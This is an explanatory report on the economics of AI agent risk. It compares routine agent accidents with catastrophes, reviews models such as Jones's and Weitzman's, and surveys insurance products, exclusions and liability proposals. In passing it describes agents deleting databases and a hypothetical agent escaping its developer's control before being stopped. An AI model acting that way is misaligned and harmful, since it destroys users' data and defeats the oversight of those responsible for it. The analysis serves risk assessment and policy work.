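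The $10 million figure also reflects American incomes. If analysts scaled it to income, they would value a death at $1 million in a country with a tenth of US income, and would count the same catastrophe as a tenth as harmful there. Many people find that unacceptable, but using a single world figure would imply that poor countries should spend far more on safety than their citizens choose to.

Adding up individual deaths may also leave out part of the harm of a whole society's collapse, which would destroy the families, cities and languages that survive when one person dies. No wage data include a price for these. Lost output has a similar gap, because it counts only what people buy and sell.

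Some harms have no natural price. Saeri and colleagues put authoritarian lock-in, meaning a permanent dictatorship, in the same severity band as 1 million deaths, but they acknowledge that the equivalent might be closer to 100 million. At $10 million per life, the first figure comes to $10 trillion and the second to $1 quadrillion. Marklund and colleagues avoid prices by proposing to measure the share of past human benefits that an agent undoes. But an analyst can't compare that share with the harm from a year of deleted databases without an exchange rate between the two.

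Even when losses are measured in ordinary money, the estimate for an event can depend heavily on whether the analyst includes indirect effects. Trout and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars in output over five years, because insurers might withdraw cover, companies might stop adopting AI and investors might pull out.

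### The break-even probability

Because the probability of catastrophe is so uncertain, it helps to ask how high it would have to be to match the harm from accidents. The break-even probability is the yearly probability at which the two expected losses are equal:

break-even probability = yearly accident loss ÷ loss from one catastrophe

A catastrophe that kills 1 million people costs $10 trillion at $10 million per life, not counting damage to property or output. The table uses that figure, the smaller $100 billion threshold, and the low, middle and high accident totals from the illustrative year.

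| Yearly accident loss | Break-even for a $10 trillion catastrophe | Break-even for a $100 billion catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.0001% (1 in a million) | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |
| $1 billion | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 1% (1 in 100) |
| $100 billion | 1% (1 in 100) | 100% |

In the middle row, a $10 trillion catastrophe has a higher expected loss than accidents if its yearly probability is above 1 in 10,000. If the catastrophe would cost only $100 billion, the probability would have to be above 1 in 100. Both events meet the definition of a catastrophe, but their break-even probabilities differ by a factor of 100.

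The break-even probability depends just as much on the accident total. The middle case of $1 billion was a median, and the average in the same example was about $7 billion. Expected loss is an average, so the break-even probability for a $10 trillion catastrophe should be about 0.07% rather than 0.01%. Analysts should also use the net accident cost. If that is negative, any risk of catastrophe exceeds the break-even point.

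Catastrophes would vary in size, so the loss in the formula should be their average. Suppose nine in ten would cost $100 billion and the tenth would cost $10 trillion. The average is then $1.09 trillion, and the break-even probability for $1 billion in accidents is about 0.09%. This figure can be compared with the range of 0.1% to 1% suggested earlier, because that range covers all agent catastrophes above $100 billion.

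The break-even probability can be used to compare the size of the two problems, but the best way to divide a safety budget between them also depends on how much each dollar reduces each risk.

### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

Jones directly accounts for the effect of spending, and asks what share of GDP a society should devote to reducing the risk of human extinction from AI. A comparison with COVID-19 prompted the work. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though Jones concedes there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

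In the model, a typical person with income y chooses how much to spend on safety, x, to maximise:

u(y − x) + [1 − δ(x)] × β × V

Here u is the satisfaction from today's consumption, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after the spending, V is the value of life afterwards, and β discounts that value because it lies in the future. The person should keep spending until the last dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it adds in safety. The risk falls with spending like this:

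δ(x) = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φe^(−αx)]

The starting risk is δ₀, the share that money can remove is φ, and α determines how quickly spending removes it. Jones's baseline assumptions are:

- a one-time extinction risk of 1%, which comes at the end of a ten-year period
- half of that risk can be removed, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part
- a life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption
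- the future loses 1% of its value for each year of delay
- people who are not yet born count for nothing

With these numbers, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Halving either the starting risk or the value of a life lowers this to 8.3%. If money can remove only a fifth of the risk, the best level of spending is 5.9%. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including starting risks from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs. In 33.1% of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

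These percentages look too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs each person about 1.6 years of consumption and lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. Jones values the life that remains after those ten years, with discounting, at roughly 120 years of consumption, so reducing the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about 0.4 years, a quarter of what the spending costs.

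The mismatch seems to come from the units. The model treats ten years of income as one unit but measures the value of life in single years of consumption, which understates the cost of safety by a factor of ten. If both are measured in years, the best choice at the baseline is to spend nothing, and spending becomes worthwhile once the starting risk exceeds about 2.4%. At a 5% risk, optimal spending would be about 8% of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, so 5% is a plausible assumption.

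The corrected model still supports very large spending, but only for people who put the risk at several percent or give some weight to future generations. The model covers extinction from any kind of AI, including deliberate misuse, so only part of the spending would address misaligned agents. It also relies on a guess about how well safety spending works, because nobody has measured how much of the risk spending a year's GDP would remove, or whether the first billion dollars would remove far more than the last.

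### The dismal theorem

Jones's model gives a finite answer because it puts a finite value on survival. Weitzman (2009) proved in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that without such a limit, the expected loss from a catastrophe may be infinite, a result he called the "dismal theorem". His main example was climate change, but the argument applies to any catastrophe whose damage has no known upper limit.

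The infinity arises differently here than in the Pareto distributions with infinite means, where dollar losses have no ceiling. A society can't lose more than 100% of its consumption. But as people get poorer, each further dollar they lose hurts more. Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar is proportional to:

c^(−η)

where c is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, a common choice, halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable to them. A 99% fall makes it 10,000 times as valuable, and as consumption approaches zero, its value grows without limit.

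The average is infinite if the probability of a collapse shrinks too slowly as the collapse gets worse. If future growth follows a bell curve and analysts know how wide the curve is, the probability shrinks fast enough to keep the average finite. But analysts have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, so they must allow for the chance that it is much greater than their estimate. Averaging over all the possible widths gives Student's t-distribution, which has a heavier tail. Under that distribution, the value of a dollar rises faster than the probability falls, so the average is infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but the average stays infinite for any finite number of them.

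Taken literally, the theorem implies that a society should give up almost everything it has for a slightly lower risk. Weitzman did not recommend this. He kept the answer finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which society in effect dies. The minimum depends on something like the value of a statistical life for a whole civilisation. If that value is 100 times yearly consumption per person, the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, the minimum is about 0.1%. He thought the usual value of a human life might be much too small for this purpose, and that nobody knows the right figure.

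### Replies to the theorem

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, argues that a dollar can't become infinitely valuable. Near-zero consumption usually means death, and people put a very large but finite value on avoiding death. If the value of a dollar is bounded, the expected loss is finite even if the tail is heavy.

In Pindyck's example, warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level. The example uses two distributions of T, one thin-tailed and one heavy-tailed, that both give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. With η = 2, the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is 13 times today's value under the thin-tailed distribution and infinite under the heavy-tailed one. The next table shows the results if the value of a dollar stops rising at some point.

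| Fall in consumption at which the ceiling applies | Thin tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| 99% | 13.0 | 63 |
| 99.9% | 13.0 | 298 |
| No ceiling | 13.0 | Infinite |

With a ceiling at 90%, the thin-tailed distribution gives a slightly higher answer than the heavy-tailed one, which supports Pindyck's view that heavy tails need not dominate. But moving the ceiling from 90% to 99.9% raises the heavy-tailed answer 25-fold. Weitzman anticipated this problem in the 2009 paper, noting that a ceiling removes the infinity but makes the result depend on where the analyst puts the ceiling. Both are right, but Weitzman's point matters more in practice because we have no evidence of how much worse a 99.9% collapse is than a 90% one.

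Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, argues that the theorem needs unusually strong assumptions. In a simplified version, the probability of very low consumption c is proportional to c^k, and a lower k means a heavier tail. The expected value of an extra dollar is then infinite only if η is at least k + 1.

To estimate k, Nordhaus examined economic declines in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Severe declines were common, with output per person falling by at least 15% in 11% of the ten-year periods and by more than half in 1.1%. Even so, the estimates of k ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5. At k = 3, η would have to be at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

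That is good evidence about wars, revolutions and commodity shocks, but weaker evidence about a catastrophe without precedent. None of these countries lost everything, and each could trade with or get aid from countries that were still functioning. An AI catastrophe might hit every country at once. Nordhaus found no case that clearly meets the theorem's conditions, but thought there were enough candidates to justify careful attention to extreme events. He mentioned "robotic enslavement" as one of the more exotic.

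Nordhaus also points out that the theorem contains no policies. If nobody could stop the largest asteroids, the damage they would do should not affect how much we spend on asteroid deflection. Similarly, the expected loss from misaligned agents could be enormous without justifying a particular safeguard, because the safeguard's value depends on how much of that loss it would prevent.

In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, a later response to critics, Weitzman (2011) put less weight on the mathematics and conceded that a heavy tail has little effect unless the damage is also severe. In a leading climate model, 10°C of warming reduced world output by only 19%. If that loss occurred two centuries from now, it would be equivalent to cutting yearly growth from 2% to 1.9%. With damage that mild, extreme warming hardly affects the results, however likely it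 is. Analysts of AI risk can also understate the damage if they value every catastrophe at the $100 billion threshold.

### Discounting

The break-even calculation compares accidents and a catastrophe in the same year, so a discount rate applied to both mostly cancels out. The rate matters if the catastrophe causes lasting harm. Suppose it permanently destroyed $100 trillion a year of output, which is most of the world's. At a discount rate of 1%, that loss is worth $10 quadrillion today, and the break-even probability for $1 billion in accidents is 1 in 10 million. At 4%, the loss is worth $2.5 quadrillion, and the break-even probability is 1 in 2.5 million.

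The best argument for discounting is that money invested today grows and people in the future will probably be richer, so a dollar will matter less to them. This argument is convincing for money but much less so for lives. A death in 2080 is as bad for the person who dies as a death today, and greater wealth doesn't make survival less important. One reasonable compromise is to discount output and property at a market rate but discount deaths only for the chance that the people at risk won't be alive by then.

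The choice of discount rate may also matter less than uncertainty about extreme outcomes, which Weitzman concluded in 2009 can easily outweigh it. For AI agents, the factor of four between discount rates of 1% and 4% is small next to the factor of 100 between a $100 billion and a $10 trillion catastrophe.

### People who would never exist

Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who would have been born later. If a trillion more people would have been born and each life is valued at $10 million, the loss would be $10 quintillion. The break-even probability for $1 billion in accidents would then fall from 1 in 80 million, which counts only people alive today, to 1 in 10 billion.

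Opponents of counting the future lives that a catastrophe would prevent argue that a harm needs a victim, and that someone who never exists can't lose a future the way someone who dies does. Few people think a couple who decide not to have a child have done something comparable to killing one.

Supporters of counting future people compare a catastrophe that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. If only present lives count, the second is about 1% worse. Most people think it is far worse, because survivors of the first could rebuild, whereas the second ends human history. That judgement is hard to explain without giving some weight to people who would have lived later.

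Giving even a little weight to future people has a large effect. Jones added future people equal in number to today's population, each with twice the remaining life of an average American today. The published answer rose from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP, and with consistent units it would rise from zero to about 5%.

Governments may not need to settle the question. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to distant generations. They object that a prominent argument from future lives would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now, and that a democratic government can't base its policy on that. Their position is persuasive if the risk to living people is substantial. If the risk were one in a billion, the case for large spending would depend almost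 entirely on future lives.

### Aversion to risk

Many people would pay more to avoid a catastrophe than to avoid a year of accidents with the same expected loss. With η = 2, a loss that takes a fraction f of everyone's consumption counts for 1/(1 − f) times its dollar value, so a 10% loss counts for 1.1 times its dollar value and a 90% loss for ten times.

A $10 trillion loss is less than a tenth of yearly world output, so if everyone shared it in proportion to income, aversion to risk would hardly change the break-even probability. But catastrophes don't spread losses evenly. If the same $10 trillion took 90% of one region's yearly income, it would count ten times as much, and the break-even probability would fall from 0.01% to 0.001%. The same adjustment should apply to accidents, since a loss that is minor for a large company could ruin a freelancer.

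The argument for giving catastrophes extra weight is that society can absorb a steady flow of accidents, because insurance and savings spread the cost, while a worldwide catastrophe leaves no one outside it to help. But extra weight can lead to more deaths. Suppose one programme would prevent 100 accidental deaths a year for certain, and another with the same budget would remove a 1-in-20,000 yearly chance of 1 million deaths, which is 50 deaths a year on average. Choosing the second because catastrophes are worse means accepting 50 more expected deaths each year. This objection is strong when the catastrophe would leave most of society intact, but weaker for a collapse, which would also destroy the means of recovery.

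### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

A large enough loss can dominate an expected-loss calculation, however unlikely it is. Nordhaus illustrates the problem with an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. Under the assumptions of the dismal theorem, they should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^20 or far smaller. Societies accept tiny risks of disaster when prevention would be ruinously expensive, and Nordhaus thinks a realistic theory should allow for that.

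Nobody also has the evidence to tell a probability of 1 in 10 billion from one of 1 in 10 trillion, yet the choice changes the expected loss 1,000-fold. Anyone could win an argument about priorities by imagining a larger disaster. At such low probabilities, it may not even be clear whether a safeguard helps, because the safeguard itself might be equally likely to cause a catastrophe.

Ignoring small probabilities makes the result depend on how the risk is divided up. Suppose there are 10,000 separate ways for agents to cause a catastrophe, each with a yearly probability of one in a million. Together they amount to a risk of about 1% a year. A rule that ignored anything below 1 in 100,000 would exclude all of them, and so the entire 1%. Aviation regulators act on failure rates of one in a billion flight hours, although they have engineering data and many flights to support their estimates.

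A rule should therefore apply to the total risk rather than to each route, and should account for the quality of the evidence. Nordhaus illustrates a useful test with earthquake building codes. Planners could calculate the safe building distance from a fault using only earthquakes with at least a 1% yearly chance, then repeat this for 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. The rarest earthquakes don't matter much if the distance levels off, but if it keeps growing, the decision depends on events about which the planners know almost nothing.

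An analyst can do the same for agents by adding ever larger and less likely catastrophes to the expected loss. At a yearly probability of 0.1%, a $10 trillion catastrophe has an expected loss of $10 billion a year, and taking a 1 in 1,000 risk seriously requires no unusual theory. The dispute over tiny probabilities matters for people who put the probability at one in a billion but still want the risk to set priorities because it could kill everyone.

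## How insurers price agent errors and where they stop

Insurers, unlike survey respondents, lose money when they underestimate a risk, so their prices could eventually help estimate the harm from routine agent accidents. Prices can't help with catastrophes, because private insurance only covers losses far smaller than those a catastrophe would cause.

### Premiums, limits and silent cover

A company pays an insurer a premium, usually every year, and the insurer pays for covered losses up to a maximum called the limit. An exclusion is a clause that removes a type of loss from coverage. Insurers also buy insurance for themselves, called reinsurance, so that a very bad year doesn't bankrupt them.

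Insurers call it silent cover when a policy covers a risk that it neither names nor excludes. For example, a policy that covers mistakes in a firm's work for clients may also cover mistakes by the firm's AI agent, even though the insurer never considered agents when it set the premium. Trout and colleagues report that silent cover made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents in March 2026. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells explicit cover for agents and benefits if silent cover looks like a serious problem.

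Unclear policy wording can lead to long disputes. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank report, cites the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought over about $1.4 billion because the insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied. The parties settled in January 2024.

### Pricing an agent policy

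Trout and colleagues start from the expected loss, adjust it for the type of agent and the industry, and then add an amount for accumulation risk:

premium = (severity × probability × usage × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The next table applies the formula to an invented customer, a bank whose agent performs 2 million tasks a year.

| Step | Assumption | Running total |
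|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | One accident per 100,000 tasks, at $5,000 each | $100,000 |
| System factor | 20% discount for strong safeguards | $80,000 |
| Sector factor | 50% more because the agent handles payments | $120,000 |
| Accumulation factor | 30% more for faults that hit many customers at once | $156,000 |
| Profit margin | 10% of the premium | $173,000 |

A 20% discount for safeguards is plausible. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for good security.

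The probability of failure is the hardest input to estimate because insurers have almost no claims history for agents. Trout and colleagues suggest that the insurer or an outside tester instead run the customer's agent on realistic tasks and count the failures. Such tests measure the agent the customer uses now, whereas claims records describe older systems and average over many customers.

Tests work well for common failures but poorly for rare ones. Suppose the bank's agent completes 10,000 test tasks without an accident. At 95% confidence, its true accident rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 2 million tasks would lead to 600 accidents and $3 million in losses, 30 times the expected loss in the table. An insurer would have to run far more tests, charge extra for the uncertainty or set a low coverage limit.

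Insurers have priced risks with little data before. Trout and colleagues write that nuclear insurers rated incidents with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s, and attribute this partly to site inspections and specialist engineers. But a reactor keeps the same basic design for decades, while a company may replace its agent's model several times during a one-year policy.

The premium also has to pay for capital, the money an insurer keeps to cover claims in a bad year. In the earlier example, 10,000 users had an expected total loss of $10 million, and a small correlation raised the standard deviation from about $1 million to $10 million. If the insurer holds capital equal to three standard deviations and investors want a 10% yearly return on it, the capital costs $300,000 a year for independent losses and $3 million for correlated ones. The correlation would therefore raise each user's premium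 from $1,030 to $1,300, although the expected loss is the same.

Customers usually know more about their agents than the insurer does, which can also push prices up. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) surveyed 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies. Companies that used generative AI heavily or had already had serious AI incidents tended to be more interested in cover. If an insurer charges everyone an average price, risky customers will find it cheap and careful ones may not buy, so the average customer becomes riskier and the price has to rise.

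### Products on sale in late 2026

AIUC sells the policy that most directly covers agent accidents, with a limit of up to $50 million per customer. CSIS reports that customers must first meet AIUC-1, a safety standard that AIUC itself maintains, and that outside testers evaluate the customers' agents every quarter. Armilla offers up to $25 million for AI errors and poor performance. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a narrower product that pays if an AI system's accuracy falls below an agreed level.

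Some insurers add AI cover to existing policies. CFC did so for seven of its products in June 2026. AXA XL added it to its cyber policies, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative AI models, which leaves out a business that simply uses ChatGPT.

Insurers advertise these limits but generally don't advertise prices. Trout and colleagues describe the products as expensive and in short supply. In the survey by Jia and colleagues, more than two-thirds of respondents said they were willing to pay at least 10% more in premiums for AI cover, but this doesn't show what anyone actually pays.

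No insurer appears to have publicised a paid claim for an agent accident, and Leung and colleagues found no published claims record for any of the AI policies they examined. According to CSIS, the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey note that older policies already pay some AI claims. They expect a specialist market to develop, as one did for cyber insurance, and think fears about insurability are exaggerated or unwarranted. They may well be right about routine accidents, although the cyber market took about 20 years to mature.

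Even the largest AI companies can't buy much cover. CSIS cites a report that OpenAI has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. That is a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case, and 0.3% of the $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe.

### Exclusions and clarifications

The Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes standard policy wording that many US insurers use. Its optional exclusions for generative AI took effect on January 1, 2026. Insurers can add them to general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims for injuries, property damage and some other harms. ISO defines generative AI to include any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including code, so the definition does not distinguish between a chatbot that drafts emails and an agent that moves money.

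More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed some of the broadest wording, which excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a company could lose cover for a claim even if the plaintiff falsely alleges that AI was involved.

A filing only gives an insurer the option to exclude AI, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) counts 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force. Even if each record is a separate policy, that is a small number in a country with millions of businesses. But *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability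 policies, and that most customers haven't checked theirs.

Brokers and lawyers may spend years working out what the exclusions mean. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over them. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

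Claims Journal reports that most cyber insurers are clarifying their cover instead of removing it. QBE says its cyber policies still pay if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. This helps less with agent accidents, many of which involve no attacker and no unauthorised access. If an agent deletes a database using access its owner gave it, a cyber policy that requires a security breach may not pay. If the owner's professional liability policy excludes AI, the owner may also have to pay for its customers' losses.

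Exclusions for widespread events are at an earlier stage. Claims Journal reports that some insurers are discussing exclusions for cases where one AI model contributes to losses at many organisations. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses from failures of upstream AI models until insurers can price them. Such a clause is hard to apply because the insurer has to find out whether the model or the customer's own software caused the loss, which is often impossible without detailed logs. According to CSIS, ISO confirmed in July 2026 that it was also drafting exclusions for agents.

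### Which threats the policies cover

Leung and colleagues used public documents from before mid-May 2026 to compare 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions: 14 AI products, six older types of policy and six sets of exclusions. For each of the 1,430 pairs, three people judged whether the product explicitly covers the threat, might cover it without mentioning it, excludes it or has no public position on it.

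| Position | Pairs | Share of pairs with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly covered | 243 | 52.7% |
| Possibly covered (silent) | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| No public position | 969 | Not counted |

Leung and colleagues based the 52.7% on insurers' marketing claims, so it does not mean that insurers would pay for about half of AI losses. They acknowledge that checking the actual contracts would show much less cover. The share also depends on which products they chose. AI products make up 14 of the 26 products (54%), so adding more exclusions to the list would have lowered the share without changing what anyone's insurance covers.

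Nine products explicitly cover claims that an AI system infringed copyright or other intellectual property, and eight cover false statements generated by AI. None explicitly covers employees' use of AI tools without permission. No product covers the combined losses insurers would face if one AI provider's failure hit thousands of policyholders.

Insurance cover also doesn't match the incidents on public record. A companion paper compared the same 55 threats with 3,054 incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products cover model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy, but the paper found no incidents of it. Only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. The incident data may explain part of this mismatch, since a slow loss of accuracy rarely makes the news.

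### Why private insurance can't cover a catastrophe

Trout and colleagues expect virtually no private insurance for losses above $50 billion. A $100 billion catastrophe is twice that level, and one that kills a million people is 200 times that level, valuing each life at $10 million.

Insurance depends on having many separate cases. An insurer with 100,000 similar customers can predict roughly how many will have an accident next year and charge each a share of the cost. Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models, and a worldwide catastrophe would affect everyone, so there would be no large group of unaffected customers whose premiums could pay for the losses.

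If one failure affected many policyholders, insurers would also face all their claims at once. Aon's Kevin Kalinich thought insurers could absorb one $400 million loss but not a thousand simultaneous losses, which would total $400 billion if each were that size.

Holding enough capital for such an event would be very expensive. Suppose an insurer promises to pay $100 billion for a catastrophe with a yearly probability of 0.5%. The expected loss is $500 million a year, but the insurer needs $100 billion available. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the capital costs $5 billion a year, so the yearly premium would have to be at least $5.5 billion, or 11 times the expected loss. By comparison, Claims Journal puts the world market for cyber insurance at nearly $15 billion in 2025.

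Insurers normally reduce this cost by using the same capital to back unrelated risks. That works less well for an AI catastrophe, which could also make share prices collapse, so insurers would lose part of their investments just when they needed to pay claims.

No institution can insure against extinction, as Trout and colleagues accept, because no insurer or claimant would be left. They argue that insuring smaller disasters with similar causes could still reduce the risk, because insurers would demand safeguards.

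### Mutuals and catastrophe bonds

One proposal is for AI developers to set up a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Members of a mutual have a strong reason to monitor one another because they share the cost of any failure. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US nuclear operators created an institute to inspect one another's plants. Their mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, supported the institute and charged lower premiums to plants with good safety records. Trout and colleagues report that serious incidents then fell sharply.

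AI developers might be less willing to let competitors inspect their work. A mutual with few members would have limited money, and a catastrophe at one company could destroy the value of the others. If five developers could each contribute $5 billion, the mutual would have $25 billion, a quarter of the cost of a $100 billion catastrophe. The mutual's main benefit would probably be safety inspections rather than compensation.

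Catastrophe bonds raise money from investors instead. Investors deposit, say, $1 billion and earn more interest than they would on a safe bond. If a specified disaster happens, they lose some or all of the deposit, which goes towards claims. Because they deposit the money in advance, nobody has to worry about whether they can pay.

A bond's contract has to define the disaster precisely, and Leung and colleagues note that there is no accepted definition of an AI disaster. A bond that paid out after a long outage at an AI provider, for example, would not pay if the model stayed online but made expensive mistakes. These bonds also provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover, according to Trout and colleagues.

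Supporters hope that catastrophe bond prices would show how likely investors think a catastrophe is. If a bond paid 3 percentage points more interest than a safe one, investors would probably think the yearly chance of losing their money was below 3%, since they also want a reward for taking the risk. But the price would not reflect the risk of extinction. Investors have no reason to demand extra interest for it, because a catastrophe bond and a safe government bond would be equally worthless if everyone died.

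### Government cover

Governments can borrow and tax on a scale no insurer can match. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US insurers stopped covering terrorism, which halted construction projects and grounded airlines until the federal government stepped in. Since 1957, the Price-Anderson Act has provided for nuclear accidents in advance, using three layers. The table applies the amounts that Trout and colleagues give for nuclear power to a $100 billion loss.

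| Who pays | Amount | Share of a $100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | About $500 million | 0.5% |
| All nuclear operators together | About $13 billion | 13% |
| Government | The rest | 86.5% |

The two private layers would cover about 0.14% of a $10 trillion catastrophe. An AI version would need much larger private layers for developers to bear a substantial part of the cost.

CSIS supports a similar system for AI but points out that it is easier to tell when a nuclear accident has happened and who is responsible. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, whereas a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies in different industries. The law would have to define in advance which failures count, or the government could face years of litigation like the Merck dispute.

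Government cover can also encourage risk-taking, because developers keep the profits from a dangerous system while taxpayers bear most of the potential loss. Trout and colleagues describe the US terrorism insurance programme as a subsidy for this reason, whereas Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest amount. Promising to cover AI losses has an expected cost from the start, even though, as CSIS argues, the government would pay nothing if no catastrophe occurred. If the yearly probability were 0.5%, the government's share in the table would cost an average of about $430 million a year. Charging developers for the cover would reduce both this cost and the incentive to take risks, especially if safer companies paid less.

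### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who co-wrote the paper by Trout and colleagues, proposes using lawsuits to make developers pay in advance for the risk of catastrophes whose damages they could never cover afterward. Courts would award larger punitive damages, beyond compensation for actual harm, when a company narrowly avoided causing a disaster.

Suppose an agent escapes its developer's control and does $1 million in damage before people stop it. If the escape had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss from that catastrophe was $1 billion. The developer would owe $1 million in compensation, and punitive damages based on the risk would add $1 billion. The company would have to pay while it still existed and had money, which would give it a reason to prevent such escapes.

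The main difficulty, as with any precursor, is that no one knows how likely it is to lead to a catastrophe. In this example, the damages would be $10 billion if the chance were 1 in 1,000 and $10 million if it were 1 in a million. A court would have to choose between these figures with very little evidence. Large penalties could also lead companies to hide near misses, which would deprive everyone else of information about the risk. Mandatory reporting and whistleblower protection would help, but some near misses would probably stay secret.

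Legal scholars also disagree about whether punitive damages should be larger or smaller. Some want to limit or ban them because unpredictable awards make liability harder to insure. This argument is good when applied to ordinary accidents, where insurance can compensate victims, but weaker for catastrophes, which private insurers wouldn't cover anyway.

### What premiums reveal about the two risks

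If insurers published their prices, premiums would help an analyst estimate accident losses. The analyst would first have to subtract profits, running costs, the cost of capital and any charge for shared faults. In the bank example, routine accidents account for $120,000 of the $173,000 premium, so using the whole premium as the estimate would overstate expected accident losses by 44%. Many AI policies also cover cyberattacks and copyright claims, and the analyst would have to subtract those costs too.

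Premiums leave out losses above the policy's limit. If accident costs had the heavy tail used earlier, with an average of $11,000, a policy with a $1 million limit per accident would pay about $6,000 on average. Its premium would therefore leave out almost half of the expected loss, even if the insurer had estimated everything correctly.

Insurance premiums leave out nearly all the expected harm from catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it owns and so has little reason to insure against damage beyond that. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $100 million a year, or 1% of the harm.

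The effect on an actual policy would be smaller still. With a $50 million limit, the same 0.1% chance adds $50,000 to the insurer's expected payments. If the insurer learned that the probability was 1%, it would have to add $450,000 to the premium, while the expected harm to the world would rise by $90 billion a year. A policy that excluded widespread events might not change in price at all. A low premium is therefore not evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely.

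Exclusions aren't evidence that a catastrophe is likely. An insurer may exclude a risk because it has no claims data, because the wording of its old policies is unclear, or because many customers could claim at once. It would have good reason to exclude a $100 billion event whether it thought the yearly probability was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

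## Whether attention follows what can be measured

An AI company can count the databases its agents delete, but it has no comparable record of how close they came to causing a catastrophe. Some people who worry about catastrophe therefore suspect that organisations put too much of their effort into dealing with accidents. Some people who study present harms suspect instead that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from people AI is already hurting.

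### Good and bad reasons to favour countable harms

An organisation has a measurability bias if it puts more effort into countable harms than their expected loss justifies. Heavy spending on accidents doesn't prove bias, because accidents may cause greater losses on average or be cheaper to prevent. But suppose that spending $1 million on preventing accidents would reduce expected losses by $3 million, and spending it on preventing catastrophe would reduce them by $5 million. An organisation that spent the money on accidents because it could measure the results would be biased.

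People also have a sound reason to favour countable harms, since they can learn whether a remedy works. Suppose a company has two possible remedies for deleted files and can afford only one at a time. One would prevent $4 million in losses a year and the other would prevent nothing. If the company counts deletions, it will soon find out which remedy works and can then save $4 million a year. Otherwise it has to guess, and saves $2 million a year on average. Counting doubles the savings in this example, but that would not justify ignoring another risk on which the same money would save $20 million.

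Rare catastrophes are also a reason to act early because societies can't learn to prevent them by trial and error. A company that loses some files can find the cause and change the agent's permissions, but nobody can do the same with an event that kills a million people. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) contrasts rare catastrophes with the overuse of shared resources, which societies can learn from experience to prevent. According to a page of the same title from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Wiener has also argued that this inability to learn, more than uncertainty itself, is the best case for precaution.

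### Injury rates at BP

The oil company BP offers a well-documented case of managers relying on the wrong measure. In March 2005, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. An independent panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker found that BP had taken a fall in personal injuries among its workers as a sign that its process safety (the prevention of events such as explosions and large leaks) was acceptable (Porretto, 2007, *BP ignored big safety issues*).

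Falls and refinery explosions mostly have different causes, so a decline in one is little evidence of a decline in the other. Years without a process accident can also be misleading. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) warned that people may become complacent during such periods, as they forget how their safety systems should work.

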